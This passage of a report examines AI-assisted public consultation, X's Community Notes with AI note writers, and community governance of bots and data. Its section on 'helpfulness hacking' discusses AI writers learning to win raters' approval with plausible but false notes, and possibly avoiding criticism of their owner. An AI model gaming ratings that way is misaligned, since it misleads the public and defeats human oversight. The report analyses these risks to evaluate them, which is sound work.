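Local government also has a legitimate reason to leave some ideas out. Gorman says many fall outside its remit and would suit businesses or community groups better. For instance, a county cannot order a restaurant chain to open a branch. But it could publish a short explanation for each popular idea it rejects or passes to others, so that residents would know when it lacked the authority to act and wasn't just uninterested.

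Neither document commits money to a project or changes a zoning rule. The strategic plan leaves detailed milestones to later five-year plans. In late 2026, it was therefore too early to say whether the vote had changed what Warren County builds.

### What did Taiwan and California do with the results?

vTaiwan's early cases show a clear path from public input to proposed law. In 2015, more than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements about Uber, the ride-hailing company, and split into one group for it and one against. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* describes what came next: a two-hour public meeting refined the results, and the proposals became a draft bill that went to parliament.

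A smaller consultation in 2016 dealt with online alcohol sales. About 450 people took part, according to MIT Technology Review. Within weeks they recommended that buyers pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could keep alcohol away from children. The government put these suggestions into a draft bill the following month.

vTaiwan's success did not last. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, credits it with helping to shape 26 pieces of national legislation, but quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator and co-creator of the process, as saying that it had handled no major decisions since 2018. His explanation was that legislators did not take the recommendations seriously because the government had no duty to adopt them. Officials did have to listen, since the Computational Democracy Project notes that staff from the relevant agencies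 were required to take part. The activist Wu Min Hsuan had already complained that the government kept vTaiwan away from larger questions such as pension reform.

Civil servants kept using parts of the method. In an interview published by archive.tw (2020), Tang said that the number of vTaiwan cases had barely changed, but that a network of officials had used a similar process for 60 cases. Civil servants ran most of those discussions. This probably made the discussions easier to connect to government work, but it also gave the government more control over the process.

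The influence of the 2024 assembly is less clear. Tang has presented it as a response to fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI), but its formal topic was how large platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of online information. In the ministry's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, Tang said that participants favoured digital signatures for advertisements and more oversight of platforms. The published survey results show support for oversight but include no question about advertisements.

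The ministry says the assembly's results "correspond to" an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed, which is a weaker claim than saying the assembly produced the bill. Fraud had been a growing priority for Taiwan's government and parliament since 2022, according to *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a study of Taiwan's response to foreign information manipulation. A more direct result was a meeting in April 2024, where international technology companies discussed the participants' concerns and responded positively to the idea of submitting their models for government evaluation.

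After deliberation, 85 per cent of survey participants agreed that platforms should have primary responsibility for the accuracy of information, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should. A minister could cite the first figure to support self-regulation or the second to support a new law. The survey would have been more informative if it had asked participants to choose between the two or divide responsibility between them.

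Engaged California had a similar problem with timing. Participants submitted 1,289 comments, and experts used generative AI to help turn them into 19 options. Participants then rated the options, and five became the action plan. Burying power lines ranked first, with average support of 92 per cent, followed by better water systems for firefighting, stronger emergency communications, help with finding financial aid and dedicated staff for building permits.

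The programme's website lists official actions under each priority. Under power lines, it includes an order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025. Five months later, in August, Suter (2025) reported in *New online platform gives fire victims opportunity to have more say* on the opportunity to help create the action plan. The vote had not happened when Newsom signed the order, so the order cannot be a response to it. Earlier comments might have influenced the order, but the website gives no evidence that they did.

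Officials would probably consider most of the five priorities after any major fire. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a partner in the programme, says the programme shows how public input "translates directly into coordinated action". Evidence that officials adopted a measure they had not planned, or dropped one they had, would be stronger.

Participation has outpaced action in other places too. Noveck reports that almost half a million people signed up to Decide Madrid, a city website where residents could propose policies. Of the 28,000 proposals submitted since 2015, only one became policy, and sign-ups fell sharply. Many proposals were probably repetitive or impractical, but residents had little reason to keep contributing. Partnerships between governments and civic technology groups are also vulnerable to changes in political will, according to research by Taiwan's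 Ministry of Digital Affairs. Lukensmeyer asks whether Engaged California will survive a new governor.

### Did the decisions become better or more representative?

There is very little direct evidence. Google Cloud reports that 83 per cent of surveyed residents believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan for Bowling Green, but it does not say how many people answered. The survey is also weak evidence of the plan's quality, because the plan had not yet been written.

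The case for wider participation is stronger. Gorman says an ordinary meeting might attract eight people, so 7,890 is a very large increase. But the outreach and the simple voting website probably account for most of this. Sensemaker helped by making it practical to ask an open question and still read the answers.

We the People has better evidence that participants liked the experience. Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* (2026) reports that 94 per cent felt represented by the conversation, and that the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 to 68 per cent. Napolitan Institute (2025), the polling organisation that ran it with Jigsaw, counts 2,700 hours of participation, or a little over an hour per person. People might feel heard after spending an hour on any thoughtful exercise, even one without AI. To test this, a comparison group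 could answer the same questions without AI summaries, or discuss them with a human moderator.

People also agree more easily on ideals than on policies. In Power 107's *AI polling*, the institute's founder, Scott Rasmussen, says the results show the United States is less polarised than it appears. But people who all value freedom can still disagree about what the law should allow, and the project did not involve settling such a dispute for a government.

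During Taiwan's assembly, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent, while participants' scores on a knowledge test rose by about half a question. This suggests that people reconsidered at least one popular proposal after learning more about it. But the ministry compared only the participants' own answers before and after, so it cannot separate the effects of discussion, briefing materials and answering the survey twice. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *National Deliberation AI Policies* used a stronger design, comparing 202 Americans who deliberated about AI rules with a control group of 273.

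Researchers would need to compare governments to learn whether a process changes government decisions, because a control group of individuals would show only whether it changes opinions. They could find counties with similar plans to make, randomly choose some to use the AI tools, and let the others consult residents in the usual way. A random sample of residents in every county could then judge the finished plans. All the counties should spend the same amount on outreach, because otherwise any difference might come from better publicity.

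Warren County could have run a cheaper test. Its eight groups of leaders began meeting before the public vote, so each could have written down its priorities, then recorded what it changed after reading the residents' ideas. This would have shown whether the public had any influence, though not whether the changes were improvements.

Fort Collins, Colorado, tested public support more directly, without relying on AI. Lukensmeyer describes how the city chose 20 residents by lottery, who spent 30 hours discussing what to do with the site of a demolished stadium. This assembly recommended a mix of recreation, nature restoration and cultural spaces. When campaigners put a rival plan on the ballot, the council added the assembly's plan. Voters could support both, and 67 per cent backed the assembly's plan while 45 per cent backed the rival plan.

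Lukensmeyer interprets this as a sign that voters trusted the deliberative process, but they may instead have preferred a plan with something for everyone. Either way, the city learned what people who hadn't taken part thought of the assembly's recommendation. None of the four AI projects produced that information. Warren County could learn something similar by asking a random sample of residents to rank its nine initiatives alongside flooding and the traffic on Scottsville Road.

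## What happens when AI drafts and the community decides what is shown?

In the government projects, the public's votes went through officials before any decision. Community Notes, a system for correcting misleading posts on the social network X, has no such step. Users write short notes that add facts or context to a post, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm shows a note to everyone if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but only people can rate notes.

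X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tested similar features. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) counts about 40,000 volunteers who write at least one note a month and 605,000 who write or rate them.

### How ratings become a decision

A note can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source, according to developer documentation from X. Raters mark it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the core of the algorithm, which predicts each rating with this formula:

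predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from past ratings without asking people about their politics, though in practice the scale roughly matches left and right. Only iₙ counts as the note's score. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for publication: iₙ must be at least 0.40, and fₙ must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

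Suppose a post claims that closing the high street to cars put ten shops out of business, when the true number is two. One note reads, "More lies from the car lobby. Only two shops closed." Another reads, "Council records list two closures since the change." Eighty supporters of the car ban (viewpoint 1) and 20 opponents (viewpoint −1) rate both notes. The overall mean is 0.2 and all the raters are equally lenient, so iᵤ is zero.

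| | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Overall average | Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | Note's helpfulness (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More lies from the car lobby" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "Council records list two closures" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first note has the higher average, but the formula attributes much of its support to the supporters' viewpoint (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for opponents). It scores 0.3 and stays hidden, while the second scores 0.5 and can appear. Community Notes and Polis's group-informed consensus both use bridging, but Community Notes places people on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups. Birdwatch's first algorithm required 84 per cent of ratings to be helpful, and researchers warned that coordinated groups could abuse it.

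The second note would still have to wait for enough ratings. To avoid publishing notes based on too few ratings, the software pulls scores towards zero, roughly as if nine extra people had each given the note no credit. After k ratings, a note that would eventually score 0.5 scores about 0.5 × k/(k + 9), which is 0.26 after ten ratings and 0.40 after 36. In November 2025, X introduced a second scoring model that can publish some notes with fewer ratings.

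A note's status can change for two weeks, so publication isn't always final either. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to do so.

### What an AI writer has to do

Anyone can build an AI writer if they have an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The rules appear in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs the program.

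- **Entry:** The writer submits at least 50 test notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and a classifier must clear at least 98 per cent of harassment or abuse. Another model then predicts whether raters would think the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion.
- **Feeds:** AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned. The smallest list has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,000 and includes posts where someone has merely asked Grok, the company's chatbot, whether the post is true. Writers need a good record to see the larger lists.
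- **Quotas:** A writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes that earn helpful status minus the number that earn unhelpful status, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.
- **Labels:** Raters see that an AI wrote the note.

If 18 of a writer's last 100 notes are helpful and three are unhelpful, its hit rate is 15 per cent and it can submit up to 200 notes a day. If at least eight of its last ten verdicts are unhelpful, its limit falls to two a day.

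The quotas are a sensible way to protect volunteers from too many poor notes. But every rule rewards AI writers for notes that raters like, and none of the entry checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started the entry process, 32 later submitted notes for rating.

### What the operators report

Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes, from people and AI together, rose by 86.0 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026, and they attribute the rise to AI writers. However, they compare two dates, and X introduced its second scoring model in between, so some of the increase may have come from the new model.

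Most of the AI notes come from SpaceXAI's own system, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that became helpful, while using only 22 per cent of ratings. It works in four stages:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. SpaceXAI trained one of them specifically on Community Notes data.
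3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. On the largest feed, the system submitted notes for only 12 per cent of the posts for which it had drafted one.
4. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

This saves volunteers a lot of work, but it also limits their control over what appears. No note appears without their approval, but they choose only among notes that a model predicts they will like, much as members using the Habermas Machine see only the winners of simulated elections. They never see an accurate draft that a model wrongly rejects.

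Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI notes and 30 per cent had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that AI adds to what people write. That is probably true for many posts, since people can't check everything. But the Community Writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts where it and another writer both proposed a note, and people may not bother to write a note if a good one is already there. The 42 per cent therefore includes an unknown number of posts that people would have covered anyway. X could estimate that number by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many still receive a helpful note.

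The authors run the system they are evaluating and built its largest AI writer. They have published the writer's code, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of the analysis.

### A field test from MIT

Li and Bakker, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They had co-written the 2025 proposal for AI notes with members of X's team, so they aren't complete outsiders. Their AI writer used Grok to find evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note.

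In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. The AI notes received a larger share of helpful ratings from raters of every viewpoint:

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X published only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of the gap. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI's. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes received 51, and the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings.

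When Li and Bakker compared only AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, the publication rates were 21.6 per cent for AI notes and 22.8 per cent for human notes, which is not a significant difference. This comparison covers only 405 notes, so it can't rule out a modest gap in either direction.

The AI's lead also shrinks when the same people judge both notes. Raters who assessed an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71 per cent of the time, preferred the AI's note 15.8 per cent of the time and preferred the human's 13.2 per cent of the time. This AI writer was probably about as good as the people who chose to write on the same posts, and perhaps slightly better.

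*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports a much larger apparent advantage for AI. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes. But people can write about any post, however obscure, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker's comparison is a better measure of writing quality because its AI and human notes are about the same posts.

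Both studies found that AI writers are worse than humans at judging whether a note is needed. In the MIT test, raters who criticised a note said it wasn't needed 36.6 per cent of the time for AI notes and 25.7 per cent for human ones. The AI sometimes corrected jokes, satire and statements of opinion.

### When people edit the AI's draft

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which involve people earlier. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

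The suggestions helped, with final versions scoring significantly higher than first drafts, especially after many revisions. Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (37.7 per cent) and least likely to adopt value judgements (1.2 per cent).

Even so, only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes by AI writers and 9.0 per cent of notes by people. Too few people rated the collaborative notes. The median one had five raters, and only 40.9 per cent of those who rated a first version came back for the second. Each revision counts as a new note, so it starts with no ratings. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. They also found that 76.5 per cent of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note. The format may reach posts that other writers miss, or these posts may be harder to correct.

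The participants were also more experienced and more polarised than other raters. Asking volunteers for more detailed contributions can improve a text, but it may also narrow the group that shapes it.

### Will volunteers stay, and can they keep up?

The proposal *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) argued that trust in the system depends on who evaluates notes, not on who writes them. The risks it named included that human writers might lose interest and that AI might produce more notes than people could rate.

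AI writers' share of the notes shown to users has grown quickly. R Street Institute put it at 13.9 per cent for the seven months to March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

There is no good evidence yet that AI writers have driven people away. R Street Institute found that people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, but its data end before AI writers became dominant. Retention was already falling before the first AI writer arrived. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 per cent were still writing a year later, compared with 34 per cent of those who started in the first half of 2024.

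AI notes could discourage human writers by being published in place of theirs, but only if publication keeps people writing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing new writers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose first note scored just below it. These notes should be similar in quality, so any difference in how many writers continued would probably come from publication. The effect was unclear. Losing experienced writers might matter more than a fall in total numbers, since the top 1 per cent of writers have written 36 per cent of helpful notes since 2024. Experienced writers can also supply local knowledge or follow breaking news in ways that are difficult for AI.

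The shortage of ratings is a clearer problem, and it also began before AI writers. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. In June 2026, 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met the algorithm's other main conditions. A third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had, but most older notes in this position received no more ratings after three days.

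AI writers seem to use raters' time well. R Street Institute calculates that X collected 304 ratings on AI notes for every one it displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. But raters could still be overloaded if the number of notes keeps growing, and the institute estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

X could also require less evidence before publishing a note. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this increased the number of published notes by 39.2 per cent. Randomly chosen users liked the additional notes about as much as the notes that only X's algorithm had published. The change would make it harder for hostile raters to block a note but easier for them to promote one. In simulated attacks, five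 coordinated accounts got 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published, compared with 4.0 per cent under X's rules.

### Could AI learn to please raters instead of informing them?

Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI trained to win high ratings might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They still recommended training AI on those ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a note and combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which would serve as the reward. They warned that a simple version would probably produce bland, similar notes, and suggested also rewarding originality.

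SpaceXAI has since trained one of its Grok writers on what people previously found helpful, and trained the model that rejects drafts to predict whether a note will reach helpful status. The Community Writer's success therefore partly reflects how well it has learned raters' preferences. This is useful if raters prefer accurate notes, but if they share a blind spot, training could teach the AI to exploit it even if nobody intends it.

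The MIT test is mildly reassuring. Among ratings that included some criticism, people called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0 and 22.6 per cent). The AI also cited sources with better records for factual reporting. But its prompts did not include ratings of earlier notes, so it had less chance to learn raters' weaknesses than SpaceXAI's writer has. Raters would also fail to report any errors that a persuasive note had hidden from them.

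### One company with several roles

SpaceXAI runs the platform, sets the publication rules, decides which posts AI writers can see and owns the AI that writes most of the helpful notes. Jay Baxter, Keith Coleman and Sophie Hilgard, who helped design the original algorithm, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on the Community Writer.

Some safeguards limit the conflict of interest. The Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as its competitors. Anyone can download the ratings and recalculate the scores, which is more scrutiny than most AI mediators allow. But competitors are still at a disadvantage, because X bans developers from using its content to train foundation models, while SpaceXAI has trained Grok on Community Notes data. The company could also change a threshold or a feed in a way that helped its own writer. Volunteers would be able to see the change in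 the open code, but they couldn't stop it.

A single dominant writer can also repeat the same mistake many times. If Grok misunderstands a topic or avoids criticising its owner, the problem could affect half the notes people see. Bridging would probably filter out an obviously partisan note, but it can't detect that a note is missing. Independent writers are therefore valuable even if their notes are slightly worse on average.

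### What approval shows about truth

A note is published only after people with different viewpoints rate it helpful, which is a demanding test. Published notes seem to have support beyond the regular volunteers. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, and Laprevotte found that when these users rated published notes either helpful or unhelpful, they chose helpful about 91 per cent of the time.

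Approval is only indirect evidence of accuracy. Suppose the note about council records had given the wrong number of shop closures, but raters had trusted it and given the same ratings. It would still have scored 0.5, because the formula uses only the ratings. Bridging makes it harder to publish a falsehood that suits one side, but it does much less to stop one that both sides believe, and it can hide a true note that one side refuses to accept.

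In a study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 human-written notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. The study predates AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of AI notes on breaking news.

Raters catch some AI errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that wrongly treated Donald Trump as a former president, which raters kept from public view. In October 2025, another AI note wrongly dated a new video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, so X didn't display it beneath the video, but thousands of contributors could already see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

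A post without a note is not necessarily accurate, since most notes go unshown because they get too few ratings, not because raters reject them.

The quality of a decision is easier to check here than in a town's consultation, because many notes make factual claims. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker had experts verify the notes. Fact-checkers could judge the accuracy of a random sample of published and unpublished notes by people, the Community Writer and other AI writers, without knowing who wrote them or how they scored. Higher ratings but more errors in the AI notes would be strong evidence of helpfulness hacking. Repeating the check after each round of training would show whether the problem was growing.

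## How have communities designed and governed the AI they use?

Community Notes volunteers decide which AI-written notes appear, but they can't change the AI writers or the publication rules. Some other communities have more control over the AI they use. Their members have trained a system on their own priorities, written a bot's instructions, decided which automated editors to admit, and set terms for the use of their language recordings. These tasks are narrower than setting rules for a general-purpose AI model, because members know what the AI is for and can usually see what it does.

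### Letting members' priorities vote

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and restaurants would otherwise throw away, and volunteers drive it to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation. A nearby one saves the driver time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people or have waited longer.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to build an algorithm that would recommend recipients. Eight recipients, six donors, six volunteers and three employees took part. The method has four steps:

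1. Each participant compares pairs of possible recipients, which differ in features such as distance and local poverty, and says which should get the food.
2. Software estimates how much weight the person gives each feature. The result is a small model that can score any recipient: score = w₁ × distance + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × time since the last donation, and so on.
3. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the available recipients.
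4. A voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings into a list of recommendations, and an employee makes the final choice.

With three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. Suppose one model from each group ranks three recipients for a delivery of bread:

| Model | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
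|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Shelter | Church | Community centre |
| Recipient | Community centre | Shelter | Church |
| Volunteer | Church | Community centre | Shelter |
| Donor | Community centre | Church | Shelter |

If the models' rankings count equally, the community centre wins with five points, the church gets four and the shelter three. But suppose the employee's ranking counts five times, the recipient's and the volunteer's twice each, and the donor's once. The order then reverses, with 12 points for the shelter, ten for the church and eight for the centre. In the study, participants chose the weights themselves, and on average they gave employees almost half the votes.

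Under the Borda count, a losing option can also affect who wins, which breaks one of Arrow's conditions. If the shelter were closed that day, two of the four models would prefer the centre and two the church, so the equal vote would end in a tie. But the Borda count has an advantage here. Kahng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the food project, showed in 2019 that it tends to give the right result even when models predict people's rankings with some error.

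*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that the process seemed fairer to them. The algorithm also distributed food better when the researchers ran it on past donations. These results come from a research prototype, and there seems to be no public evaluation of the system in everyday use, so it is unclear whether employees would have followed the recommendations or whether participants would have updated their models as needs changed.

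The method also limits what people can ask for. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. A parent can rank the schools on offer but cannot use the ranking to ask for a better school. Similarly, a volunteer could tell the food algorithm how much distance mattered but could not suggest recruiting more drivers so that it mattered less. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) treats combining preferences mathematically as only one of several traditions of participation, which also include civic participation in public decisions.

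### Writing and testing a bot's instructions

Language models let people say what they want in ordinary sentences, which removes some of these limits. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026), in *Botender*, built a tool with which members of a Discord server (an online chat community) can design a shared bot without writing code:

1. A member proposes a task, which consists of a trigger (when the bot should act) and an action (what it should do).
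2. The software generates five test messages and shows how the bot would reply to each.
3. Members vote on whether the replies are good or bad, discuss them and edit the instructions. After each edit, the software reruns the saved tests, so members can see whether fixing one problem has brought back another.
4. Once the proposal has enough upvotes (three by default), members can put it into effect.

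To write test messages, a language model looks for wording in the instructions that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to harm the community, then writes a message that would expose the problem. For example, one server's task responds to "angry or aggressive language" by imitating an old cowboy calming his horse. A good test might be an angry message from someone whose friend has just died, because the instructions would apply but few members would want the joke.

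Kuo and colleagues first asked 90 people to compare these tests with ordinary ones for the same instructions, and most said Botender's tests revealed more ways to improve the bot. In a five-day trial that followed, 31 people on six servers made 137 proposals and put 69 tasks into effect. Participants said 59 per cent of their edits responded to specific test cases and 37 per cent to general issues.

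The tests sometimes changed a group's decision. One group became reluctant to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how it dismissed people's feelings. Another had doubts about a task that mentioned religion, but approved it after seeing that the replies were appropriate. Before adopting a chatbot, a council could likewise show residents 20 sample replies, which they may find easier to judge than a page of principles.

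Participants agreed that the bot reflected their community's needs and culture, with an average rating of 6.1 out of seven. But the 31 participants made up only about 5 per cent of the servers' 594 members. The other members did not help design the bots and were not asked whether the bots reflected their culture. On the largest server, six people designed a bot for 429. Participants also received $100 each and had to create or edit a proposal every day, so their activity does not show how many people would take part unprompted.

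### Admitting and policing automated editors

Wikipedia's volunteers have more experience of governing large-scale automation. On English Wikipedia, anyone who wants to run a bot must first describe its task in public. Other editors can comment, and a member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually authorises a short trial. If the edits are sound and the task has community support, the group approves the bot. The operator remains responsible for its edits, and an administrator can block the bot if it malfunctions.

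A short trial can catch a faulty bot, but slower social effects are harder to see. Kuo and colleagues note that bots Wikipedia volunteers built to undo vandalism also discouraged new contributors, though the bots may have looked successful when judged one edit at a time.

Language models let people bypass the bot rules by pasting AI-written text into articles from ordinary accounts. Volunteers might need hours to check text that took seconds to generate. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found in 2024 that detection software flagged about 5 per cent of the English articles created that August.

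Editors responded with increasingly strict rules. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had checked its AI-written text, such as remarks meant for the chatbot's user or references to works that do not exist. In November 2025 they adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch with language models. In March 2026 they extended this to ban using the models to generate or rewrite article text, except for basic copy-editing of an editor's own writing and for translation.

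The deletion rule is practical because administrators can check a false reference without proving who wrote the text. The broader ban is harder to enforce because chatbot text may go unnoticed if someone removes the obvious signs, and people who happen to write like a chatbot may come under suspicion.

Editors have also persuaded the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, to pause an AI experiment. In June 2025 the Foundation planned to show AI-written summaries above articles to a sample of mobile readers, but editors objected strongly. The pause is good evidence that editors have real power, though readers, some of whom might have liked the summaries, had little say.

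### Setting terms for data and knowledge

Wikipedia's editors can keep AI-generated text out of their articles, but they have less control over AI companies that train models on those articles, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text on certain conditions. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, chose not to release its data so freely.

In 2018 Te Hiku asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases aloud. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software, and has since reported that the software transcribes the language with 92 per cent accuracy. The software makes it easier to search and preserve recordings of older speakers.

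Te Hiku developed a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from and does not claim to own them. Anyone who wants to use them must ask permission, and Te Hiku considers whether the use would respect Māori customs and benefit Māori people. It has turned down companies that wanted the data.

The drawback of this control is that well-meaning researchers can't simply download the recordings and improve on them. Te Hiku argues that open release mostly helps organisations that already have money and computing power, which could then sell Māori people products made from their own language. That concern seems reasonable for a small language community with few other sources of bargaining power.

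The licence only binds people who get data from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as te reo Māori. Researchers at Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not shown where the audio came from or that it had the right to use it. A company can therefore build a model of a community's language even if the community refuses to supply data.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, sets out broader principles that grew out of workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019 with participants from several Indigenous communities. It uses "protocol" to mean customs for conducting relationships properly more than a fixed procedure. Under its guidelines, developers should begin with the needs of a particular place, accept obligations to the community and respect its control of its data. The contributors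 emphasize local knowledge and do not claim to speak for all Indigenous peoples, so a developer would still need to work out the terms with each community. The paper does not test whether its guidelines lead to better systems.

### Snohomish County's assembly on AI

Residents of Snohomish County, Washington, had no comparable control over their government's AI. The county was already using Microsoft Copilot, licence plate cameras and a tool that suggests questions to emergency call operators. After journalists revealed how officials in the area were using ChatGPT, the county council supported an assembly to recommend rules.

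Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that Civic Genius, the organiser, posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers. It chose 40 people to reflect the county's population by age, gender, race, ethnicity and geography, and offered them $500 each for about 40 hours. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 residents deliberated, but according to Greene Barrett only 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations, so more than a quarter of the balanced group was missing by the end.

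KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the three weekends. Members first heard from experts and studied the county's list of AI tools. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an AI operator, and began drafting recommendations. On the third they edited the drafts and voted anonymously by phone. Thirty-five recommendations received the 80 per cent support needed to pass.

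The members' recommendations include rules that people should make all final decisions, that staff should disclose when AI helps answer residents' emails, and that residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks. Members also proposed an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each AI system by risk and plan audits. The only unanimous recommendation was much vaguer, and even strong supporters of AI could accept it. It was that the county should use AI only if it is the best solution after considering matters such as accuracy and accountability.

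A high threshold protects minorities from rules they strongly oppose, but it also favours the status quo. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job, received 79 per cent support. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the total needed. Three people had left since the first day and eight more had never arrived, so the result could easily have been different. The final report listed this and several dozen other proposals with majority support, so the council can still see them.

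Some members changed their minds. One who had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether came to see its value for services such as translation, and a software engineer began to give more weight to social effects. These accounts are encouraging but can't show how opinion changed across the group. A formal evaluation may help, but FIDE North America, the organisation assigned to carry it out, would also advise on the design, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*.

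The choice of speakers also deserves scrutiny. They included academics and a former prime minister of Norway, but also a city council member who works for Dell and the head of Civic Marketplace, a company that works in government procurement. Civic Marketplace later supported Greene Barrett's favourable article about the assembly. No county employees spoke, so members could not question the people they were writing rules for.

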